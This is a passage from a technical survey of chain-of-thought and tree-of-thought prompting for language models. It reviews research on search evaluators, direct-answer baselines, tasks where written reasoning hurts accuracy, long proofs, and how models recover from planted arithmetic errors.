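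The scores are now out of date. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on complete search trees, including dead ends, and it solved every game in their test. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81 percent with a different search order, which can stop as soon as it reaches a solution.

The tree improved accuracy only a little on problems where a chain already did well. Yao and colleagues tried a generic version in which GPT-4 wrote five strategies, voted for one, wrote five solutions from it and voted again. On 100 questions from GSM8K, accuracy was 86 percent with a chain and 90 percent with the tree. On 100 from StrategyQA, which depends more on general knowledge, it was 82 percent with a chain and 83 percent with the tree.

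### Results on logic problems

*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) provides the most useful test on logic. It uses five datasets in which a model receives facts and rules and must classify a hypothesis as true, false or unknown. He and Roy checked the proofs by hand and counted a proof as correct only if every step supporting the answer was valid. This comes much closer to measuring logical errors than checking only the answers does. The table shows GPT-4o's results in percent. The last column is their own search method, designed for logic.

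| Dataset | Chain of thought | Tree of thought | LogicTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNLI | 51.3 | 69.3 | 78.7 |
| ParaRules | 69.0 | 75.0 | 96.3 |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | 83.0 | 86.5 | 99.0 |
| ProofWriter | 73.5 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| RobustLR | 79.6 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| All examples | 72.0 | 83.1 | 95.6 |

Tree of thought also beat a single chain on the other two models, raising the overall score from 51.2 to 66.5 percent on GPT-4o-mini and from 73.6 to 83.4 percent on Llama-3.3 70B. This is good evidence that searching reduces logical errors on problems like these, but weaker evidence that the search is worth the extra computation, because He and Roy did not compare it with a vote over many chains.

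Their explanation of the remaining failures is specific to logic. Take the rule "If someone is kind and tired, they are quiet." To extend a branch that begins with "Kevin is kind", the model has to find both the rule and the fact that Kevin is tired, and it often picks irrelevant premises. If another branch has already derived that fact, the model can't use it, because ordinary trees don't share results between branches. LogicTree keeps all derived facts in a common list and looks first for the rule, then for the missing facts. This works because the datasets already separate facts from rules, which ordinary text rarely does.

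*Logic-of-Thought* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds logical statements to the prompt before the search starts. The model extracts the statements already in the problem text, a Python program derives new ones from them, and the model puts the new ones into words. The program uses three laws. Double negation makes "not not p" equivalent to "p". Contraposition turns "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". Transitivity combines "if p then q" and "if q then r" into "if p then r". From "if it is a snake, it is a reptile" and "if it is a reptile, it has no fur", the program can derive "if it has fur, it is not a snake".

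The test ran a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 ProofWriter questions that need five steps of deduction. Direct answers scored 51 percent, tree of thought 70 percent, and tree of thought with the added statements 78 percent. With 100 questions, part of the 8-point improvement from the added statements could be luck. The number of valid states per search barely changed, from 7.70 to 8.09.

These figures do not show that a tree beats a chain, because Liu and colleagues did not run a chain on the same questions. On a separate set of 985 ProofWriter questions, a zero-shot chain scored 69.8 percent, almost the same as the tree's score on its 100 questions. Adding the derived statements to that chain raised its score by only 0.7 points. On LogiQA, another dataset they used, the addition lowered the chain's score slightly, mainly because the model had extracted some statements wrongly. The Python program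 applies the three laws without error, but it does not correct wrongly extracted statements before deriving new ones from them.

On some logic tests, a tree search has little room to improve on a single chain. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ProntoQA, a set of simple deduction problems. The fine-tuned model solved 99.7 percent of them with a single chain and 100 percent with a tree.

### Why the state evaluator limits the search

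A branch that leads to the answer has to survive every round of pruning. Suppose that only one branch does, and that the evaluator wrongly drops it 10 percent of the time at each of three levels. If those errors are independent, the branch survives with probability

$$0.9^3 = 0.729,$$

or about 73 percent. The search then fails on more than a quarter of the problems even if the model proposes every correct step. With ten levels, the branch survives only 35 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance over three levels, the evaluator would have to keep the right branch about 96.5 percent of the time at each one.

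Judging each state several times helps only with errors that vary between runs. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. The evaluator's average scores are 82 for the state (7, 8, 12), 80 for (7, 8, 2) and 76 for (4, 7, 1). Only the last can reach 24, as 4 × (7 − 1), but a search that keeps the two highest-scoring states drops it. More judgements would make those averages more precise without correcting the ranking.

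They also measured such errors on route-planning problems with 50 stops. Even with 16 scores averaged per candidate, keeping only the top four candidates discarded the best next step in 64.4 percent of cases, and keeping the top six discarded it in 39.1 percent. These cases were all what they call conflict frontiers, so the figures are not general error rates.

The paper also works out how large a difference between states must be before pruning is safe. Suppose a state's average score can be wrong by up to $L$ points, however many times the evaluator repeats its judgement. Two equally good states can then score up to $2L$ apart, so the program can safely drop a state only if it trails by more than $2L$. The same errors can also hide up to $2L$ of a real difference, so the true difference must exceed $4L$ to guarantee that the program can recognize it. If scores can be off by 5 points, the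 true difference must be more than 20.

Qian and colleagues suggest keeping every state that scores within a certain margin of the best one, rather than a fixed number of states. They choose the margin using held-out tasks whose solutions a program can verify, so their method requires such tasks.

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to help. They simulated evaluators by giving them the right answers and reversing their scores a set share of the time. CodeLlama-13B wrote the solutions. When the evaluator was right 80 percent of the time or less, tree search did worse than writing five complete solutions and picking the one with the highest score. Tree search needed about 90 percent accuracy to do better, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

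The real evaluators mostly fell short of the 90 percent threshold. Given a correct and an incorrect database query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so about 65 percent of the time. On school mathematics the figures were 93.8 and 72.1 percent. These models are old and the tasks were not logic puzzles, so the threshold is only a rough guide for newer models or for logic puzzles. Outside evidence helped a lot. On one of the two query datasets, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 67 to 90 percent when Chen and colleagues rejected queries that would not run and showed it the results of those that did. For a logic puzzle, the equivalent of running the query would be running a program that looks for contradictions.

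Tree search may not help even with an evaluator trained for the job. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, combined Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a model trained to score steps in mathematics. Across 23 tests, the best tree search averaged 71.9 percent, while choosing the highest-scoring of eight finished chains averaged 72.7 percent with less computation. The scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search depends on those early scores, which can be ignored when choosing between finished chains.

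The proposer can also be the weakest part, because the evaluator can only choose among the branches it is given. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 as proposer with GPT-3.5 as evaluator solved 64 percent of games, and swapping the roles reduced that to 31 percent. Yao and colleagues concluded that proposing was the bottleneck in that game.

Turning off pruning doesn't work well either. In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct boards because they contained rare words such as "agend", which it took for a typo. Without pruning, the search found three solutions it had missed. But the share of correct words fell from 60 to 41.5 percent, because the search spent too much of its limited time on bad boards.

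### Fixed budgets and larger problems

A search also has to finish before its token budget runs out. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tree search on mathematics problems, using Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with limits of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. One kind estimates the value of a state by repeatedly continuing from it to the end. With 3,000 tokens on the 8B model, this search gave no answer to 74 percent of the problems in Math500, a fairly hard test. With 10,000 tokens, it gave no answer to 31 percent.

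The other kind, which merges similar branches, often ran out of branches after about 2,000 tokens, so a larger budget helped little. Its fixed similarity threshold for merging seemed to discard far more branches on the 3B model than on the 8B. On GSM8K, the 3B model produced an answer to only about 42 percent of the problems at any budget, compared with about 94 percent for the 8B.

A search that works well on small problems can also fail on larger ones. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to find paths through 10×10 grids described in words. Tree of thought solved 95.0 percent of new grids of that size but only 42.7 percent of 20×20 grids, even though a search counted as successful if any of its first 100 end states was correct. When they trained the same base model on whole search trees, it solved 91.5 percent of the larger grids in one attempt, so those grids were not too hard for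 a model of that size. The tree-of-thought search repeatedly took its steps from a model that had learned only direct routes through small grids.

### What has to be designed for each task

A chain of thought needs one prompt. A tree needs at least four decisions, and a reasonable choice for one task can be wrong for another. For the full knights-and-knaves puzzle, they might look like this:

| Decision | A reasonable choice | A likely mistake |
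|---|---|---|
| Step size | Settle one person | Settle all three at once, so that the evaluator sees only finished solutions |
| Proposal prompt | Offer both kinds for A | Ask for the most likely kind, which removes a branch before anyone judges it |
| Judging prompt | Say "impossible" only for a contradiction | Ask for a score from 1 to 10, which invites a preference between equally possible branches |
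| Stopping rule | Stop at an assignment that passes every check | Stop after a fixed number of steps, whether or not C's statement has passed |

In logic, stopping at the first assignment that passes every check can give an unsupported conclusion, because one such assignment shows that a conclusion is possible, not that it follows. In the shorter puzzle, which lacks C's statement, the branch "A is a knave" ends without a contradiction. A search that stops there would correctly label C a knave, but it would also label A a knave, which the premises don't settle.

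To show that a conclusion follows, the search has to check every branch and find the conclusion true in every remaining solution. It can drop a branch that contradicts the premises, but not one that just looks unpromising. The usual tree-of-thought search, which keeps the best few states, is designed to find a solution, not to prove that there are no others.

Each decision also adds something to tune. Trying three versions of each of the four decisions would give 81 combinations. At 60 calls per question, testing them all on 100 held-out questions would take 486,000 calls, while comparing three chain-of-thought prompts on the same questions would take 300.

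## Testing whether written reasoning helps on a given task

Chains and trees both use more tokens than a direct answer, so it makes sense to check first whether written reasoning helps on the task. The usual measure is the gain, or accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points. But many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer. If a model reasons in both conditions, its measured gain will be close to zero even if the reasoning helps a lot.

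### Two kinds of direct answer

The requested baseline is a model's accuracy when the prompt asks for only the answer. On Smullyan's shorter puzzle, a model told "Give only the final answer, without any working" could still write a paragraph about A and B before it gets to C. The forced baseline is the model's accuracy when the experimenter begins the reply and cuts it off after a few words. On the same puzzle, the reply would begin with "C is a", so the model could write "knave" without having room to reason first.

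Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this choice matters. Only 4 of the 20 published comparisons they examined had constrained the direct answer. They then tested 29 downloadable (open-weight) models of up to 35 billion parameters on questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard. Each model answered every question with a chain of thought, under the requested baseline, and under the forced baseline, which allowed at most 16 tokens after the opening. They used 24 prompt templates, which varied in wording and layout, and averaged the gains.

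A requested answer counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens. On average, the models gave long answers to 43 percent of the questions on each mathematics test and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, but individual models ranged from 0 to 100 percent on GSM8K. Even when told "Do not show any working under any circumstances", they gave long answers about a third of the time. Some of the extra text only restated the question. A language model judged a sample of the answers and found a reasoning step in 63 percent of the long ones on GSM8K, 68 percent on MATH-500 and 44 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1 percent of the short ones.

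Changing the baseline changed which of two models gained more from written reasoning in 20 percent of pairs on GSM8K, 21 percent on MATH-500 and 18 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the template did so in 4 to 8 percent of pairs.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a change to the prompt appears to help or hurt. Adding five solved examples without reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points in the requested condition but raised it by 2.9 points in the forced condition. The examples led the models to answer briefly, and the share of long answers fell from 44 to 4 percent, so in the requested condition the examples removed reasoning that had been raising accuracy.

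### Correcting for reasoning nobody asked for

Let $C$ be accuracy with chain of thought, $F$ forced accuracy, $R$ requested accuracy, and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

$$R = wC + (1-w)F, \quad \text{so} \quad C - R = (1-w)(C-F).$$

The right-hand side is the corrected gain, which predicts the gain over the requested baseline from the gain over the forced one. Counting $w$ doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and 50 questions were enough to estimate it well on the mathematics tests.

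The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500 it gave long answers to 79 percent of requests, and its gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points. The corrected gain is

$$(1 - 0.79) \times 16.0 \approx 3.4 \text{ points},$$

and the observed gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 3.9. Someone who saw only the 2.7 might conclude that this model hardly needs written reasoning, when it was in fact writing some in most of its "direct" answers.

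When the forced baseline isn't available, running the correction backwards gives only a rough estimate. Dividing 2.7 by 0.21 gives about 13 points, which isn't far from 16.0, but the same division widens the interval to roughly 7 to 19 points. If $w$ is close to 1, the result is almost meaningless.

The correction's two assumptions hold only roughly. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0 percent of the time, while chains of thought on the same questions were right 46.9 percent of the time and forced answers 17.7 percent. Even so, the corrected gain misordered 24 of 406 pairs of models there, compared with 84 for the uncorrected forced gain. On GSM8K, it misordered 48 instead of 83.

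The correction failed on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many answers there are long names, so length is a poor indicator of reasoning, and only 20 percent of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Chain of thought also added a median of only 0.7 points on this test, so there was almost nothing to correct.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only with lenient scoring. The strict scorer accepted an answer only inside a required box, and many short answers were correct but had no box. With strict scoring, the corrected gain misordered 70 of 378 pairs, compared with 68 for the uncorrected gain. When the scorer also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, the correction reduced the misordered pairs from 85 to 47.

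Scoring can distort a single model's gain too. On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters usually gave the number without the box. Its gain over the requested baseline was 85.4 points with strict scoring and 56.8 with lenient scoring. Something similar happened in the 2022 coin-flip test, where a closing phrase produced more than half of the gain.

Results from the same model show that the forced baseline has problems too. The model almost never wrote long answers, so the correction predicts nearly the same gain under both baselines. But under lenient scoring, its accuracy was 51.2 percent when its reply began with an open box and 40.2 percent when it didn't. Starting the reply with an open box evidently changed something other than the amount of reasoning.

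Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, so the choice depends on the test's purpose. A team that will ask its model for the answer alone should use the requested baseline, because that is how the model will run. A researcher who wants to know whether the written steps matter should use the forced baseline. Some flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, which makes it more important to state how the direct answer was obtained.

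### Which tasks gain

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking coin flips or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with chain of thought and 56.1 percent without.

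They also ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Gains were moderate on datasets that require applying explicit logical rules. Questions on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no gain, although people would normally say they require reasoning.

MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, covers both kinds of subject. Up to 95 percent of the gain from written reasoning on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output, which is good evidence that the gain came mainly from calculation. The equals sign is a less useful guide for logic puzzles, because a sound deduction about knights and knaves needn't contain one.

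Sprague and colleagues investigated why these tasks gain by separating planning, which means turning the problem into a formal statement, from execution, which means working out the answer from that statement. In the full knights-and-knaves puzzle, writing the chain of equivalences is planning and going through the possible assignments is execution. Models that wrote a plan but then answered immediately usually missed most of the gain. Working through the plan step by step recovered it, and giving the plan to an external solver usually did better still. Chain of thought is therefore most likely to help when a task has many small operations to keep track of, but a program could often do such tasks more reliably.

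These comparisons mostly used requested baselines, so they may understate the gain for models that reason anyway. The ranking of tasks doesn't seem to depend on the baseline, though. When Ariel and colleagues checked it on BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when measured against the requested baseline, and 18.2 points more against the forced one.

The average gain for logic, 6.9 points, is harder to use because the category mixes deduction with analogies and guessing rules from examples. That average could include large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

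### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where chain of thought hurts performance. They tested language models on larger versions of six psychology tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. The models consistently did worse with chain of thought on three of the six.

One task was an artificial grammar. The model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string fitted. Another was picking out a face from five similar ones. In the third, the model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80 percent of the time, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o learned all ten labels in 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly, but took 12.5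 with chain of thought. It often never learned all ten, levelling off at about eight. It kept relying on the 80 percent feature when it could have looked up the plate in the earlier feedback. A prompt that told it to match license plates removed the problem.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two of those tasks and for a logic task where the results were mixed.

| Task | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
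|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Artificial grammar | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Face recognition | GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Face recognition | Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Spotting a contradiction | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 93.9 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 81.6 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Claude 3 Opus | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2 | 68.2 |

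The contradiction task is the most relevant to logical errors. Each problem pairs "If A then it is always the case that B" with either "A, but it is not the case that B" or just "It is not the case that B". Only the first pair is inconsistent. Written reasoning took GPT-4o from barely better than guessing to nearly always right, but it lowered the scores of the two models that did best with direct answers by a few points. A gain on one model is therefore weak evidence that another will improve, even on the same logic problem.

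Tree of thought helped little on the grammar task. GPT-4o scored 64.6 percent with tree of thought, 62.5 percent with chain of thought, and 94.0 percent with direct answers on a subset of the problems. Liu and colleagues also compared that 94.0 percent with 57.7 percent for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. This 36.3-point difference, their most striking figure, is between two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of it. They also chose their six tasks because thinking hurts people on them, so the harm they found on three of the six doesn't show how often chain of thought does harm in general.

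Newer models have similar trouble. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, letting models reason for longer helped with questions about what a speaker means socially but hurt on some physics and wording tricks, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning went with failure on questions about what other people believe. This could be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the length caused some of them. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy usually rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls.

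### Average accuracy and consistency

A test that asks each question once can miss another kind of harm. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School gave eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt asked for the answer without explanation, another added "Think step by step", and the third gave no instruction.

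For the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt generally raised average accuracy over the direct prompt. The gain ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini (not statistically significant) to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Replies took 35 to 600 percent longer, or about 5 to 15 extra seconds. Many of the models wrote some reasoning even with no instruction, so the step-by-step prompt improved accuracy less over that baseline.

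By contrast, the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 runs rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change significantly for GPT-4o, and fell for the other three models, including a drop of 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Average accuracy can rise while this stricter measure falls. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly when it answers directly, and is right 96 percent of the time with a chain. The average drops by only 4 points, but the chance of 25 correct answers in a row drops from 1 to

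$$0.96^{25} \approx 0.36.$$

If accuracy rises from 10 to 50 percent on a hard question but falls by 4 points on an easy one, the average improves by 18 points, yet the model isn't reliable on either question. A majority vote would almost always get the easy question right, but it would get the hard one right only about half the time.

The three reasoning models gained little from being told to think. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while replies took 20 to 80 percent longer. Since the questions test scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, these figures don't measure how many logical errors the prompt removed. Meincke and colleagues still show why a test should ask each question more than once, particularly if a single wrong answer would have serious consequences.

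### Long proofs

The theory of transformers described earlier implies that written steps should help most on problems that need many of them. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found nearly the opposite on some logic problems. They built a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which deals with simple statements joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A model had to label each one true or false. For example, "p implies that q implies p" is true whatever p and q stand for. The statements come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

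Tong and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) existing Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on the new data instead of prompting them to think step by step. They trained one version to write the proof before the verdict and another to give the verdict immediately, which the paper calls direct prediction. Both versions were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested on statements with longer proofs.

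The statements fall into four groups that differ in depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct stages in a proof, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of distinct statements with a given number of basic propositions. Renaming the letters doesn't make a new statement, so "p implies q" and "q implies p" count as one, but "p implies p" is different.

| Group | Shape | Which version did better |
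|---|---|---|
| All propositional statements | Broad, fairly shallow | Proof first, especially in larger models |
| Statements using only "implies" | Broad, fairly shallow | Proof first, especially in larger models |
| Checking whether a proposition appears in a list joined by "or" | Very narrow | Direct prediction |
| Pigeonhole statements | Narrow and very deep | Direct prediction, by up to 50 points |

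The pigeonhole principle says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. The principle is simple to state, but a proof in propositional logic has to deal with the possible placements, and its length can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. The dataset's version is even harder because each pigeon can use only some of the holes. The 50-point lead came from a model with 7 billion parameters, the largest that could be trained on this group.

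Much of the damage came from proofs that never ended. The proof-writing models generally made fewer ordinary mistakes, such as calling a false statement true, but on deep problems they often failed to reach a verdict. Unfinished and invalid proofs call for different remedies, and a single accuracy figure combines them. Direct prediction may also have succeeded partly because the groups were narrow, so a shortcut that works on short examples could keep working on long ones. When Tong and colleagues replayed the generated proofs in Lean, some of those with correct verdicts were invalid.

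The same pattern appeared in a much simpler setting. A one-layer transformer learned chains such as "A implies B" and "B implies C", then had to judge links between more distant letters. As the number of separate chains grew, direct prediction became less accurate on distant links, while the version that listed the intermediate letters stayed accurate. Direct prediction did better when chains were longer. Doubling the network's width roughly doubled the chain length it could learn with direct answers, but increased it only by a factor of about 1.4 with written steps. Written steps scaled worse in this setting because of dilution, meaning that the relevant letter was harder to pick out of a longer list.

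These results apply to models that imitate fixed formal proofs. A model that has learned to reason in ordinary language and can take a shorter route may behave differently. Still, the results are a reason to test long problems separately from short ones.

### The cost of a wrong step

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyze this trade-off mathematically in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*. They treat a chain as a series of smaller questions, each built from the original question and the earlier questions and answers. For 7 × 26, the steps might be 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The benefit of the chain is that it replaces an unfamiliar question with familiar ones, so a model that has only learned single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can solve the problem.

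The cost is that an early mistake changes the later questions. If the model thinks that 7 × 6 is 48, it will go on to add 140 and 48 and get 188. The addition is right, but the answer is wrong. The theory therefore splits the expected error into two parts:

$$\text{total error} \le \text{error in the last step of a correct chain} + \text{error from following a wrong chain}.$$

The size of the second term depends on how much mistakes grow. Let $\phi$ limit how much the model's answer changes when its question changes a little, and let $\delta$ limit how much the next question changes when the earlier questions and answers do. In the simplest case, the worst possible error after $K$ steps is proportional to

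$$\phi\delta\,\frac{1-(\phi\delta)^{K-1}}{1-\phi\delta}.$$

With eleven steps, this is about 1 if $\phi\delta = 0.5$, 10 if $\phi\delta = 1$ (where the formula becomes $K-1$), and 2,046 if $\phi\delta = 2$. Mistakes can therefore fade, add up or compound. They can also compound when $\phi\delta$ is below 1, if $\delta$ alone is greater than 1.

Logic puzzles probably have little of the stability this bound requires. Replacing "B is a knight" with "B is a knave" changes one word but can reverse every conclusion that follows. Zhang and colleagues prove that without such stability, the second term can be as large as the scoring allows, even for a model whose answers are always very close to correct.

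The theory fits the results of Tong and colleagues fairly well, since broad tasks offer more new questions to break into familiar steps and deep ones offer more chances to go wrong. But it doesn't cover the most visible failure in those results, because it fixes the number of steps in advance, so every chain ends. It also doesn't provide values of $\phi$ and $\delta$ for real language models. It can help explain a loss of accuracy, but testing is still needed to find out whether a particular model will lose accuracy on a particular task.

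### Running the test

A reasonable test has four conditions:

| Condition | What the model gets | What to record besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" and a fixed form for the answer | Tokens, time and unfinished replies |
| Requested baseline | "Give only the final answer, without any working" | Tokens, time and the share of long answers |
| Forced baseline | The same request, with the reply already begun | Replies that cannot be read as an answer |
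| Vote over direct answers | The requested prompt, sampled several times | Total tokens |

The test includes the vote because a chain uses more computation than a direct answer, and Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both the same amount. The forced baseline must be dropped on services that don't let the user write the start of the model's reply. The same scoring rules should apply in every condition, and they should accept a right answer in the wrong format, or the test will partly measure how well the model follows instructions.

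The test questions should be about as long as those in the real task, with results reported separately for short and long problems. For logic, "follows", "contradicts" and "cannot be determined" should each be the right answer about equally often, because otherwise a model can score well by favoring one. Averaging results over a few wordings chosen in advance also helps, as does repeating at least some questions five or ten times to see whether the answers are stable.

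How many questions to use depends on how small a gain would matter. Since every condition uses the same questions, only those whose result changes carry information about the gain. If $b$ of $n$ questions are right only with chain of thought and $c$ are right only with the direct answer, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

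With 200 questions, $b = 30$ and $c = 10$, the gain is 10 points and the standard error is about 3.1. The 95 percent interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from 4 to 16 points. With the same proportions, the interval would extend about 8.5 points each way for 100 questions, 5 for 300 and 3 for 800. These figures assume the questions are independent, so ten versions of one puzzle with different names don't count as ten questions.

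Ariel and colleagues used only 100 questions per model in their small trials, which was enough because they needed only a rough ranking to choose which third of 29 models should get chain of thought. When it was unclear how the models would be used later, the safest choice was to split the direct answers evenly between the two baselines. For a single model, direct answers usually take so little compute that both baselines can be run on every question.

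A chain is worth using if the gain in accuracy is worth more than the added cost. Suppose a chain costs 0.2 cents more per question than a direct answer, and a right answer is worth 4 cents more than a wrong one. The gain must then exceed 0.2 / 4, or 5 percentage points. In the example with 200 questions, the best estimate is 10 points, but the interval reaches down to 4, so the gain may be too small. With 800 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from 7 to 13, and the chain would be worth using. The vote must meet the same test, and it is the better choice if it does as well as the chain with fewer tokens.

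The choice of baseline matters less for deciding whether to use a chain of thought than for ranking models. With cutoffs of 2, 5 and 10 points, the two baselines led to the same decision for 84 to 97 percent of the models, because most gained more than any of the cutoffs. Strong models are the most likely exceptions. With a cutoff of 5 points, Qwen4-Max's forced gain of 16.0 on MATH-500 would justify a chain of thought, but its requested gain of 2.7 would not. Both figures are useful here, because the instruction to think step by step adds little when the model is already reasoning, but cutting its replies short to save tokens would lower its accuracy a lot.

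A gain in accuracy still doesn't show how many logical errors the chains contain. To find out, someone has to read a random sample of them, including ones with correct answers, and check whether each step follows. It's also worth reading the chains for questions that the model got right only when answering directly. If most of those chains stop before reaching an answer, a higher token limit may be enough, but it won't fix invalid steps.

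## Logical errors that survive step-by-step reasoning

The same errors recur across chains of thought. Some are plainly invalid steps. Others are harder to spot because every sentence looks fine, but the model left something out or didn't get its answer from the reasoning it wrote down.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

A chain can fail even if every step follows from the premises. Saparov and He built the ProntoQA deduction problems to study this in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022). In one problem, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. Once the model has written "Fae is a carnivore", it can apply either of two rules, and only one leads to the answer. If it writes "Fae is a mammal", the step is valid, but the model may go on to infer that Fae is a vertebrate and an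 animal, and never return to the rule that carnivores are not herbivorous.

Saparov and He tested text-davinci-002 on problems with grammar so simple that a program could translate each sentence of a chain into logic and check it. Each prompt included eight solved examples. On five-step problems with invented words such as "wumpus", 93.2 percent of the model's steps were strictly valid and only 5.9 percent were invalid. But accuracy on those problems fell to about chance when the premises came in the reverse of the order that the proof needed. In the failed proofs, the first departure from the correct path was far more often a valid but useless step than an invalid one. The model sometimes returned to the correct path, but this became less likely the longer it stayed off it. Neither voting over several chains nor including backtracking in the solved examples changed the pattern.

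In a chain, this failure appears as a run of true but irrelevant conclusions, followed by a guess or "cannot be determined". It is a logical error because the model fails to draw a conclusion that follows from the premises. The tested model did much better when the categories matched the real world, since it could skip steps using what it already knew. A test that uses real categories, such as cats, may therefore overstate how well a model plans a proof. The tested model is four years old, and five-step problems of this kind are now easy.

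### Errors that add up and errors that models repair

Suppose that a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the answer. Ten steps then succeed with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

With 100 steps, the figure is 0.6 percent. The usual objection is that models sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. If $p$ is the accuracy per step and the model repairs a share $r$ of its errors in time, the chance of success over $n$ steps becomes

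$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

With $r = 0.8$, a ten-step chain succeeds about 90 percent of the time and a 100-step chain about 37 percent. A model that repairs most of its errors can complete much longer chains, but its accuracy still falls with length.

Researchers estimate how well models repair errors by planting some. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a GSM8K word problem, with the result of one equation changed, and had them finish it. In one case "42 + 14 = 56" became "42 + 14 = 54", and GPT-4o-mini went on to halve 54. Given a similar error, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and recalculated. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models, with 100 problems each.

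| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

The two smallest models lost more than 50 points, while no large model lost more than 8. Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance or to models treating the given solution as an instruction.

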